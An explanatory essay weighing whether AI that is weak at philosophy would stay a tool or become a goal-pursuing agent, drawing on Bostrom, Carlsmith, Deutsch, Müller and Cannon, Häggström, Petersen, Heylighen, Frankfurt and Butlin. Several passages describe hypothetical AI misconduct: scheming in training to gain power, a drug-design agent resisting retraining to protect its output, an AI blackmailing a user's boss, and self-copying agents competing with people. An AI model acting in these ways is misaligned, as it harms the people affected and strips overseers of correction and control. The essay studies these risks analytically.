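# Whether AI that is weak at philosophy would stay a tool or become an agent

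## What is claimed, and what would "tool", "agent" and "weak at philosophy" mean?

A *philosophically limited AI* is strong at science and engineering but weak at open philosophical questions and at *reflection on values*, which means examining one's own ends, asking whether they fit together or deserve pursuit, and revising them. Such a system could be very good at designing drugs. Given the structure of a protein involved in a disease, it would propose molecules that bind to the protein, predict which of them would damage the liver, and work out how to make the rest. But if asked whether a longer life in pain is better than a shorter one without it, it would string together slogans from several moral theories and miss the conflict between them.

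People who worry about advanced AI disagree about what weakness at philosophy would mean for safety. Some hope it would keep an AI system a tool, because a machine that never examines its goals wouldn't stick with any for long. Others answer that AI systems acquire goals through training on tasks, which requires no philosophy.

### The two arguments

The hopeful argument runs as follows.

1. An AI can be strong at science and engineering and still be poor at reflection on values.
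2. Coherent long-range goals arise only in a system that reflects on its values.
3. So a philosophically limited AI would not form coherent long-range goals.
4. A system without such goals does not steer the world towards outcomes of its own accord.
5. So a philosophically limited AI would remain a tool.

"Coherent" here means that a system's choices fit one consistent set of goals across situations and over time. The reply is shorter.

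1. Developers train AI systems by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when reward follows them.
2. On long tasks, reward tends to follow when a system picks actions for their outcomes and tries another way when something blocks it.
3. Nothing in this process requires the system to examine its ends.
4. So training can turn a philosophically limited AI into an agent, and weak reflection protects no one.

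**The hopeful argument and the reply differ on whether coherent long-range goals require reflection on values.** Line 2 of the hopeful argument is that they do, and the reply works only if they don't. But a system that pursues a target persistently until its task ends does not yet have goals beyond that task, so someone could accept the whole reply and still hope that long-range goals will not develop.

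The hopeful argument seems to have no single author, and its parts appear in different places. K. Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on reflection. *A Case for AI Safety via Law* (2023) summarises his model, in which AI systems can be superintelligent in narrow domains without being general or truly agentic. He argues that long-range subgoals would waste resources on the tasks in question, so developers can train them away.

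The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's work gives line 2 some support, though he does not draw the hopeful conclusion from it. His *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AIs would fake good behaviour in training to gain power, imagines a model that is rewarded for collecting gold coins. Training gives it a jumble of hazy impulses in favour of gold coins, which is enough for it to perform well. The model then reflects on these impulses, puts them in order, and concludes that what it "really wants" is the most gold coins over all time. Carlsmith compares this to people who started with the mixed drives that evolution gave them and arrived at very long-term goals through ethical philosophy. On this story, a system that could not reflect in this way would be left with its jumble of impulses. But the story describes one route to long-range goals, and line 2 holds only if there are no others.

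Line 1 has critics too. Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) infers from it that good goals will not emerge automatically as a system gets smarter. Bostrom's thesis is about which goals a system has, while line 1 is about how well it can think about them, but both assume that a system can be skilled at achieving goals without having good judgement about which goals to pursue. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects an absolute separation between the two as highly unrealistic, arguing that knowledge and values evolved together in living things because both served survival and growth. It is unclear how far this applies to systems that never had to keep themselves alive.

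### Tools, agents and what lies between

A tool-like system returns an output when asked and does not steer the world towards an outcome on its own initiative. A road map is a simple example. An agent chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects, or because training shaped it to reach them, and it adapts when something blocks it. A courier who finds the bridge closed and takes the ferry is an agent. A satellite navigator is in between. It finds a new route after a missed turn, but a person chooses the destination and drives.

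So agency is a matter of degree, and *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes three dimensions for assessing it. The paper is about language-model agents, which are language models run in a loop with tools and memory so that they can carry out multi-step tasks. A builder can illustrate each dimension.

- *Preference rigidity* is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and habits of decision across tasks. A builder who uses oak whatever the client ordered has a lot of it.
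- *Independent operation* is how far a system proceeds without human oversight, making reasonable assumptions where it could have asked. This builder rarely telephones the client.
- *Goal persistence* is how steadily a system pursues a goal past obstacles, changing its strategy and keeping its aim. When the timber yard shuts, this builder finds another.

The three dimensions can vary separately. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent in charge of critical infrastructure might combine high persistence with low rigidity and low independence. They treat all three as distinct from intelligence and offer the list as a starting point. Their proposed method for measuring the dimensions inside a model has not yet been tested.

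The drug designer shows why the distinction matters. In one version, a chemist types in a protein and receives a list of molecules. In another, the chemist puts the same model in a loop, gives it a budget and an account with a laboratory, and tells it to deliver a compound fit for animal trials. When a synthesis fails, the system designs another route and orders again. The second version is far more independent and persistent than the first, but it has no better grasp of which aims are worth having. The hopeful argument could still hold, since the aim came from the chemist and may lapse once the compound is ready. But it supports at most the conclusion that such a system will not carry a stable aim of its own from one task to the next.

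### Four abilities under one word

"Reflection" runs together at least four abilities, and the hopeful argument looks stronger than it is if they stay mixed.

Suppose a woman wants to run a marathon. She picks a training plan, which is *choosing means*. When her knee swells, she drops the hill runs and swims instead, which is *abandoning a failing plan*. Later she notices that she wants both the race and her evenings with her children, and she decides how much of one to give up for the other. This is *making her values consistent*. Finally, she may ask whether the race was ever worth wanting, decide that it wasn't, and give it up. If she wanted the race for its own sake, it was a *final goal*, and giving it up is *revising a final goal*. If she wanted it only as a means to something else, such as her health, it was an *instrumental goal*, and giving it up is another change of plan.

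*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of how researchers talk about artificial general intelligence, similarly distinguishes skill at achieving goals from the ability to determine which goals are worth pursuing. It warns that a field which counts only the first as intelligence prepares the way for agents that optimise for their designers' goals and cannot question them. Such systems would still be agents, which is consistent with the reply.

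A good drug designer must be able to choose means to a goal and abandon plans that fail. A philosophically limited AI is by definition good at work like this, so it has both abilities. It also needs enough consistency to weigh potency against toxicity the same way from one day to the next, though it might contradict itself on whether curing the young matters more than curing the old. It most clearly lacks the ability to revise its final goals.

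That lack gives the hopeful argument little support, because a miser who has never questioned the worth of money still has very coherent goals. Coherence is more likely to require making values consistent, since coherence is a kind of consistency. The dispute is then over whether a system has to think about its values to make them consistent, or whether training can make them consistent without such thought.

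### How training supplies the skills

A language model starts with *pretraining*, in which developers train a neural network on an enormous amount of text to predict each next fragment from the fragments before it. After each prediction, a small adjustment to the network's internal numbers makes the right fragment more likely next time. The resulting network can continue a laboratory report, a sermon or an argument on a forum. The training text includes both good and bad philosophy, and pretraining does not reward the network for bringing anything about in the world.

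In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the system attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a score, or reward, and training makes the actions that led to a high score more likely. An *episode* is the stretch of activity over which training adds up reward, such as one maths problem or a long coding job. Some graders are people or other models. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, an essay on how training affects open-ended thought, says that the recent gains in maths and code came from RL with checkable answers, and that developers interleave the various kinds of training. A system that designs drugs could earn reward whenever a simulation shows a molecule binding tightly, but no comparable check exists for an answer about which lives a health service should extend first.

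### Why philosophy might lag behind science

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has argued for years that this difference will leave AI worse at philosophy than at science. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* he compares philosophy to hands, which image generators used to draw with four or six fingers. Good training data on hands was scarce, but the problem was fixable because anyone can spot a bad hand, people understand the anatomy, and developers can take more photographs. Good training data on philosophy is also scarce, and it is mixed with a great deal of unhelpful text labelled philosophy, but the same remedies aren't available. Nobody can quickly produce more good philosophy, nobody has a good explicit account of how philosophy works, and it is hard to tell whether a problem is any nearer to a solution.

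Wei Dai regards the lag as a danger. His earlier *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* holds that a good long-term future requires right answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard. His forecast of the lag is also the first premise of the hopeful argument, in which the lag is a safeguard. The hopeful conclusion could be false even if his forecast is right.

Some evidence on the mechanism comes from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025). It studies *conceptual questions*, which have no accessible right answer and no agreed method, but on which argument still makes progress. The researchers gathered 951 critiques of short position texts, rated them by hand, and compared the ratings with those of language models. One text claimed to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises were that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to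 marry Madeline, and that all her beliefs are true. A critique objected that the first premise already contains an "ought". The human raters gave this critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, since the premise only reports a belief, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

Cooper and colleagues also compared models with and without "thinking", the long written reasoning that developers train mostly on maths and code, and found that it barely helped. With thinking, Claude Opus 4.1's error went from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, on a measure where random ratings score 0.173. Both changes were within the margin of error. Their best guess is that training on checkable answers does not carry over to conceptual questions, but the experiment did not vary the training. Newer and larger models did judge arguments better, which suggests that philosophical skill rises with general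 ability even if training on maths does little for it.

*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* also asks whether such training does harm. A grader that scores "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, never rewards admitting uncertainty, and in philosophy the best answer is often that the question is confused. The essay's author knows of no test that compares models across training stages on this kind of work, so the harm is still conjecture.

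The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, doubts that a lag is inevitable. He argues that evolution never selected people for true beliefs about free will or the nature of time, but they gained philosophical knowledge as a side effect of selection for general reasoning. Building a superintelligence might have the same side effect, though he "could see things going either way". Carlsmith also thinks that philosophical ability will probably arrive by default. Bentham's Bulldog adds a caveat that matters for the four abilities. Careful reasoning might only make a system's beliefs consistent with one another, without correcting bad starting points. Such a system would have consistent values but be unable to correct them, which is close to the worst case for the hopeful argument.

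### What the tests measure

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement so far. The index combines three tests and runs from 0, for random guessing, to 100.

An expanded version of the argument-rating test carries 60% of the weight. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports the score on this test as the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. The estimated ceiling is about 85, because experts disagree with each other. A second test checks whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are logically consistent, for instance whether it ever calls "A and B" more probable than A alone. The third consists of multiple-choice questions in decision theory about situations where others can predict the decision-maker's choice or are copies of the decision-maker.

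In August 2026 the top model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the index, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision-theory questions correctly (random guessing gets 40%, according to Epoch AI), while the best scores on the other two tests left clear room for improvement. This is roughly the pattern to expect if Wei Dai's argument is right, because the decision-theory questions are the ones with objectively correct answers.

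In science, Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* concludes that models have saturated GPQA, a well-known set of graduate-level questions. Comparing the two results doesn't show the size of any gap, because they share no scale and an easier test saturates sooner whatever its subject. Desai (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, gives another reason for caution. Across 56 benchmarks and 53 models, tests with different labels, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge", often ranked the models as similarly as tests with the same label did, and in some cases a shared format mattered more than a shared subject.

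These tests also don't measure the abilities in dispute. Rating someone else's argument is different from examining one's own ends. The consistency test comes closest to measuring whether a model can make its values consistent, but it covers only what the model states in answer to questions, and a model might state consistent preferences and act on others over a long task. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes "Philosophy Bench", which records whether models lean towards duties or outcomes in 100 ethical scenarios but, despite its name, doesn't measure their skill at philosophy.

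There is no good measurement of the gap between scientific skill and reflection on values. An *AI Philosophy Competition*, whose judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, is accepting essays written mainly by AI until 31 October 2026, with results due at the end of the following January. The results will be evidence of how well AI systems write philosophy, but not of whether a system can revise its own final goals.

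## Why might a system that cannot question its values lack goals of its own?

Even if Wei Dai is right and AI systems remain much worse at philosophy than at science, the hopeful argument must still show that such systems would not form coherent long-range goals. Four arguments in the literature come close to showing this, although none was intended to.

A "goal of its own" can mean a goal that a system chose, or a goal that governs what the system does, wherever it came from. A conscript ordered to hold a bridge did not choose that goal, but it still governs what he does. The four arguments give much stronger support to the claim that an unreflective system did not choose its goals than to the claim that it has none.

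### Objectives that somebody else chose

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computation, argues in his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that today's AI programs are the opposite of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could think as people do. His example is a chess engine. From any position, the engine has to search an enormous tree of possible continuations for one that ends in checkmate or at least a draw. Every improvement since Alan Turing's 1948 design has come from confining the search more narrowly to branches likely to end that way. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but halfway through a game it could decide to play the most interesting move, invent another game, or refuse to play. The engine cannot consider any of these options, and Deutsch thinks this inability is what enables it to play chess.

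David Deutsch has since put the point more sharply, saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" (The Decoder, *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*).

1. To think is above all to choose and revise one's objectives.
2. Programmers define an objective for an AI program and build or train the program to meet it.
3. The program cannot consider any other objective.
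4. So the program does not think, and has no idea what it is doing or why.
5. So it is an obedient tool, or a "Totally Obedient Moron", as Deutsch puts it, borrowing a phrase from elementary introductions to computers.

The word "obedient" is misleading here, because a chess engine obeys the objective in its code, which may not be what the person at the keyboard wants. A father who hopes his daughter will win her first game has to change the engine's settings, because otherwise it will checkmate her. If she blocks one attack, it finds another. Deutsch himself calls checkmate the engine's "immutable goal", so he grants that the engine has a goal and shows only that it did not choose it. To conclude that it has none, he would have to add that an objective is a system's goal only if the system could have chosen a different one. That rule may be sensible for assigning praise or blame, but it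 doesn't help predict what the engine will do next.

Deutsch would also reject the hopeful argument's starting point. He thinks that people arrive at new objectives the same way scientists make discoveries, by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had reached the solution, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. On his view, then, a machine that did first-rate science on problems of its own choosing would be choosing its motivations as well, which leaves little room for a philosophically limited AI.

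He also expects little from a mind with one obsession. He argues that early human societies trained their members so thoroughly to conform that almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years. Their creativity was diverted, though not into the relentless pursuit of a single goal, and in that distorted form it could not solve unexpected problems. If this carries over to machines, an AI that cannot question its objective will be weak. But the hopeful argument is about an AI that is strong at science, so that weakness does not support it.

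### Clever planning and fixed goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis says that a system can be highly intelligent and still have fixed values. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. That skill could serve almost any goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complex goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

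The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, but people often read it as a claim about what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that one well-known wording invites this mistake. It says that very few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible, and readers easily conclude that almost all of them are equally likely.

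The orthogonality thesis describes agents, which already have goals, so it cannot refute someone who thinks that a philosophically limited AI would not be an agent. It does rule out the claim that no clever machine could have a silly goal it has never examined. Bostrom allows for such a machine even if there are objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. He says a system could be a superb planner and still lack some faculty needed for that understanding, which is close to a description of a philosophically limited AI.

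The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to how others use the thesis. They reconstruct the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity as follows.

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept both premises but think that "intelligence" means something different in each. The claim about control is plausible for *general intelligence*, the human kind and more of it. People can ask whether a goal is worth having, so a general intelligence could too. The claim about goals is plausible only for *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find means to a given goal. Their example is a superintelligent Go player. People who worry about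 AI expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, but not that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to expect the first two realisations but not the third.

An optimist about philosophically limited AI could adapt their argument.

1. To escape human control, a system would need general intelligence.
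2. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals.
3. A philosophically limited AI cannot reflect on its goals.
4. So a philosophically limited AI would not escape human control.

Even if this works, it does not show that the system has no goals. Müller and Cannon's description of instrumental intelligence implies that a system that cannot reflect has a goal it cannot change, because its designers give it an objective that stays the same however capable it becomes. Their example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent, which cannot revise what counts as reward.

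The adapted argument also depends on the claim that escaping control takes general intelligence. Müller and Cannon support this claim by pointing out that a chess program knows nothing about the world beyond the board, and they ask how it could ever act there. But the drug designer from the previous section can already act in the world through its budget and laboratory account. The chemist connected it to suppliers and technicians, so it did not have to reflect on anything to gain that access. Müller and Cannon also suspect that a superhuman planner would have to understand people, including their ethical reflections. That may be true, but predicting how a regulator will judge a drug trial is different from asking whether the drug is worth making. They also accept that an instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

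### Would reflection change the goal?

Müller and Cannon assume that a system able to reflect on a bad goal would probably give it up. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, disagrees. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that a system can examine its final goal and find good reason to keep it.

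Suppose an AI's final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and something prompts it to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its goal has not changed yet, so it judges both options by how many paperclips they would lead to. The answer is nearly always to keep the paperclip goal. Bostrom calls the resulting tendency to protect one's final goals *goal-content integrity*.

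The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine could not look beyond its goal and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal came along, rather than simply making paperclips. He allows for special cases, such as a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The machine would then rewrite its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. Bostrom gives a milder example, in which an agent adopts the final goal of honouring its commitments so that others will make deals with it.

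Häggström acknowledges a gap in his reply. If there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent system could discover and would be compelled to act on, reflection could overturn the paperclip goal. His answer to Lindenfors would then also be somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible. He doubts that all these conditions hold, but does not rule it out.

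The philosopher Leonard Dung thinks that even this exception gives little comfort. His paper *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* reports a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41% towards the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. But he argues that the second view is about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine writes that killing is wrong and then kills people without hesitation, someone who holds this view will say that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that does not make the machine any less dangerous.

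This dispute is about systems that can reflect, but it also matters for those that can't. If reflection usually leaves a final goal in place, a system that never reflects is in much the same position as one that reflects and keeps its goal. The optimist still has a point, because a system that never considers its own goal might not try to stop anyone from changing it. A chess engine, for example, does not resist an update. But goal-content integrity, the tendency to protect one's current goals from change, requires only reasoning about means. A drug-designing agent could work out that retraining, like a power cut, would leave it with fewer finished compounds, without asking whether compounds are worth having.

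Dung argues that something outside an AI system's reasoning may fix its final goals. This is his reply to optimists who ask why machines wouldn't revise their final goals, as people sometimes do. In reinforcement learning, developers choose the *reward function*, the rule for giving reward. They can train systems to become very good at obtaining almost any kind of reward, provided it does not come too rarely. Some systems trained on video games have learned to circle forever because doing so collected points. Dung leaves open whether developers would have the same freedom with a system that could handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. He also assumes that the reward function determines the system's final goal, which needs its own argument.

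### Goals too vague to pursue as they stand

The philosopher Steve Petersen doubts that a real machine would have a goal as exact as that of Häggström's machine. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) uses a series of questions to show that even "maximise paperclips" is imprecise. Do staples count? What about a clip only 20 nanometres long, or one so flimsy that it snaps when used? If the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into clips, so that nobody can use them, are they still paperclips? Programmers could not answer every such question in advance. Showing the machine a sample and asking for more of the same would not help much, because the machine would still need a way to tell which similarities matter.

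Petersen concludes that the machine would have to learn what its final goal is. This raises a puzzle that he traces to David Hume. A system can learn which means are good by checking whether they serve its final goal. But to learn the final goal itself, it would need a further standard, which would then seem to be its real final goal. Petersen's solution is *coherence reasoning*. The system compares possible versions of its goal with one another, with its beliefs about the world and with the actions available to it, and adjusts all of them until they fit together. For example, if one version both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometres, the system has to change something to remove the conflict.

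Petersen then extends his argument to ethics. The machine's designers had reasons for giving it its goal, so it would have to consider what they wanted paperclips for. It would find no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's, and would end up trying to reconcile everyone's. Petersen is cautious about this reasoning, and gives about a 30% chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical.

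His argument is about systems that reason well about their ends. Turned around, it seems to help the optimist about systems that reason badly.

1. Nobody can fully specify a complex goal in advance.
2. So a system can pursue a complex goal only if something settles the details.
3. Settling the details takes reasoning about ends.
4. A philosophically limited AI cannot reason about ends.
5. So a philosophically limited AI cannot pursue a complex goal.

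Of the four arguments, this comes closest to what the optimist needs, since it would explain why a system that is weak at philosophy would struggle to pursue any goal. But it relies on the claim that only reasoning about ends can settle a goal's details, and they can be settled in other ways. A boy whose mother tells him to tidy his room may settle what "tidy" means by pushing everything under the bed. A paperclip machine could use an image classifier that gives staples a low score and bent wire a high one, which would give it a definite target, though perhaps an absurd one. The drug designer could decide what makes a compound "fit for animal trials" by copying the thresholds in old laboratory records. Poor reasoning about ends is likely to produce crude goals, but a system can pursue a crude goal very effectively.

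Petersen himself describes another way to settle the details of a goal. Evolution gave animals rewards for eating, mating and so on, which together lead to reproduction on average, without giving them an explicit goal of reproducing. He suggests that several reward signals might similarly teach a machine a complex goal, and he counts balancing such signals as a form of coherence reasoning. But if that is enough to fix a goal, a philosophically limited AI could do it too. The optimist's argument works only if coherence reasoning is too hard for such an AI and there is no easier way to fix a goal, and Petersen's example suggests that there is an easier way.

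Petersen also makes an exception for simple goals. Perhaps designers could specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size so precisely that the machine had nothing left to learn about its goal. If so, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble".

A system might also fail to make its goals consistent. Petersen's example is Hortense, a character named by the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that she is indifferent to any pain she will feel on a future Tuesday. To save a little money on anaesthetic, she books a painful operation for next Tuesday. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she might hire thugs to drag her to the clinic. Petersen thinks Hortense is so incoherent that she hardly counts as one person.

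An AI that could not reconcile its goals might resemble Hortense, as might Carlsmith's gold-coin model before it reflects and puts its impulses in order. Such an AI would have no single long-range goal, as the optimist predicts. But Hortense makes plans, anticipates resistance and hires people to overcome it, so she is not much like a tool. The optimist would need a further reason to think that a system with conflicting goals will be passive.

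### Values that come from staying alive

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, published in August 2026, Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argues that language models have no goals of their own because they do not work to keep themselves going, a reason that has little to do with reflection. Living things must keep rebuilding themselves or die. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, its sense of taste substitutes for natural selection by rejecting food that might have killed it. Over billions of years, evolution built up layers of such substitutes, which together steer an organism towards survival and growth. A language model whose data centre loses power just stops and does nothing to restore the supply.

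1. Inherent values arise in systems that have to maintain themselves and that natural selection has shaped to do so.
2. Language models are not systems of this kind.
3. So language models have no inherent values, only "acquired preferences", and they take their goals from users.
4. So they have no drive to dominate people or to preserve themselves.

Heylighen says explicitly that this concerns where the goals come from. A language model can pursue a goal, and can form subgoals that serve one supplied by a user. He also does not think that having goals, even inherent ones, requires reflection. A bacterium changes direction when the food around it thins out, and he treats this as a primitive case of being driven by values. He reserves the conscious choice of goals for humans and probably other mammals.

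Heylighen's argument shows that such an AI is safe only if we also assume that goals taken from users will not lead to dangerous intermediate goals. In his own example, they do. A user who is about to lose his job asks an AI for help, and the AI looks for incriminating material with which to blackmail the boss. Heylighen thinks developers can prevent obvious cases like this by training the AI to respect moral limits. He may be right, but then the AI is safe because of its training rather than because it lacks goals of its own.

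Heylighen's other argument against dangerous intermediate goals is directed at the orthogonality thesis. No system can consider every possible course of action. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would face 30⁶⁰ sequences, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. This is a version of the *frame problem*, the difficulty of telling what is relevant without first examining everything. Heylighen thinks that values solve it by directing attention to what matters, and that language models have absorbed such values from human writing. A language model asked for a better way to make paperclips will suggest machines and materials. It won't suggest using human flesh, because hardly anything people have written makes that a plausible next step. A machine that ignored all values except the number of paperclips would have no way to narrow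 down the endless possibilities.

But chess is a poor example for his purpose. As Deutsch explains, chess engines avoid searching the whole tree by concentrating on the branches that look likely to end in checkmate. They pick out what is relevant very effectively while serving a single fixed goal. Müller and Cannon point out that game-playing systems such as AlphaZero are already superhuman. The world is far messier than a chessboard, and Heylighen is surely right that no machine could list in advance every obstacle to making paperclips, from termites to meteorites. But a machine may not need such a list, just as the courier who finds the bridge closed can take the ferry without having planned for it.

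If the frame-problem argument succeeded, it would show that capable AI systems have many human values. That might make them safe, but they would still have goals, and being bad at philosophy would not make them any safer. Much would depend on what people select AI systems for. Heylighen describes reinforcement learning as a more efficient form of the trial and error behind evolution, and he expects AI to remain submissive as long as systems survive by being useful to people. He warns that this could change if AI agents could copy themselves with variations. The agents that spread best would multiply, and they might come to compete with people for electricity. Like bacteria competing for food, they could do this without examining their values.

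## Can something act for ends it cannot judge?

A bacterium that swims towards food may seem too simple to count as acting. Philosophers of action ask how the things a creature does differ from the things that merely happen to it. If acting required judging one's own ends, an AI weak at philosophy could not be an agent, and the hopeful argument would need little more support. Some philosophers require roughly that much of an agent. Others require less, and one of them describes a creature much like this AI.

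### The creature that doesn't care what moves it

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt separates two levels of desire. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A *second-order desire* is a desire about one's desires, such as a smoker's wish that he didn't want cigarettes. Frankfurt cares most about the *second-order volition*, which is wanting a certain desire to be the one that moves you to act. His example of someone with a second-order desire but no such volition is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients, but doesn't want to act on it.

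Frankfurt calls a creature that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions a *wanton*. He counts very young children as wantons, along with every non-human animal that has desires. He compares two drug addicts who have the same physical condition and always end up taking the drug. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it. The wanton addict has never considered whether he wants his craving to determine what he does. He may feel an aversion to the drug as well as a craving, but he has no preference about which one he acts on, and he acts on whichever is stronger.

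Frankfurt thinks being a person depends on the structure of the will, and the wanton addict's will lacks that structure. An unwilling addict who gives in can say with some justice that the craving moved him against his will. The wanton addict can't, because he never preferred either outcome of the struggle. But he still acts. Frankfurt defines wantons as agents and allows that a wanton may "possess and employ rational faculties of a high order". If the wanton addict's dealer leaves town, he can work out who else sells the drug and how to raise the money.

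The drug-designing AI could be a wanton of this rational kind, very good at finding compounds and indifferent to whether it should want to find them. But being bad at philosophy would not guarantee this indifference. Frankfurt says that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake. A man can be fiercely attached to his ambition for terrible reasons. An AI might likewise prefer to keep its current aim without being able to say anything sensible about the aim's worth, and it would then be harder to correct than a wanton.

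A wanton also needs desires, and some people doubt that a machine can have any. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language-model agents have both beliefs and desires on a wide range of philosophical accounts. On the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account, a desire is roughly a sentence in an inner language that helps to cause behaviour. An agent that keeps "deliver a compound by March" in its memory, and acts as it does because of that sentence, seems to have a desire in this sense, with English as its inner language. The paper concedes that someone who thinks desires require a psychology built like ours may disagree. Much less is known about second-order desires. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) reported that no research had investigated whether AI systems are capable of the self-reflection those desires require, or what such self-reflection would mean for a machine.

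Frankfurt later gave an account of action that requires even less. He was responding to a problem with Donald Davidson's view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, that an action is a movement caused by a suitable belief and desire. Davidson himself imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves the climber that his grip slackens and the man falls. The belief and desire caused the movement, but the climber did not let go on purpose. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Frankfurt answers that an agent guides its movements while it makes them. If the climber had been letting go on purpose and the rope had stuck to his gloves, he would have pulled his hands free. Frankfurt thought that spiders guide their movements in this sense, though nobody supposes that they review their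 ends.

### Goals from learning

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin looks for the most basic difference between agents and everything else. He thinks a certain kind of learning is essential to agency. People also make plans, feel emotions and reflect on their motives, but he says none of this seems essential.

He starts from Fred Dretske's theory that an action is behaviour that learning has tied to an inner state because that state indicates something about the world. For example, a bird's visual system enters a particular state whenever red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at the pellets and finds them tasty, and pecking becomes tied to that state. A thermostat also responds to an inner state that tracks the temperature, but it never learned to do so.

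Butlin objects that Dretske's theory would count AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, as an agent. AlexNet learned from labelled examples (*supervised learning*). After each guess it received the correct label and adjusted itself, until an internal pattern reliably accompanied pictures of pandas and produced the answer "panda". That satisfies Dretske's conditions, but AlexNet isn't pursuing anything. Its answers don't affect which picture comes next, so it could not have learned to give an answer for the sake of what would follow.

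Reinforcement learning differs on both counts. The learner finds out how much reward it got but not what it should have done, and its outputs change the situation it faces next. Butlin's example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Suppose that picking up a key in one of these games earns nothing, but the key opens a door worth 10 points. DQN keeps an estimate of the total reward that will follow each move in each situation, and after a move it adjusts the old estimate in the direction of this error:

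R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, Q(s, a) is the old estimate for making move a in situation s, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best move in the new situation, and γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. If γ is 0.9, the program has learned that opening the door is worth 10, and its estimate for taking the key is still 0, then the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate rises. After enough games the estimate approaches 9, and the program will take the key even when another move would earn 2 points immediately.

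The program now takes the key because of what the key leads to. Butlin calls this *instrumental behaviour* and builds his definition of an agent on it. In his definition, an agent produces some of its outputs selectively, in response to its inputs, through a process that includes learning. That process must be sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to promote a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode.

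Butlin explains why this amounts to having a goal by comparing learning with natural selection. Hearts exist because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive, so pumping is their function. Similarly, training preserves the parts of AlexNet that help it label pandas, so those parts have a function too. But neither a heart nor AlexNet has goals. In reinforcement learning, we can also explain the whole system's behavior over many steps by how those steps contribute to later reward. Butlin thinks this kind of explanation attributes a goal to the system itself.

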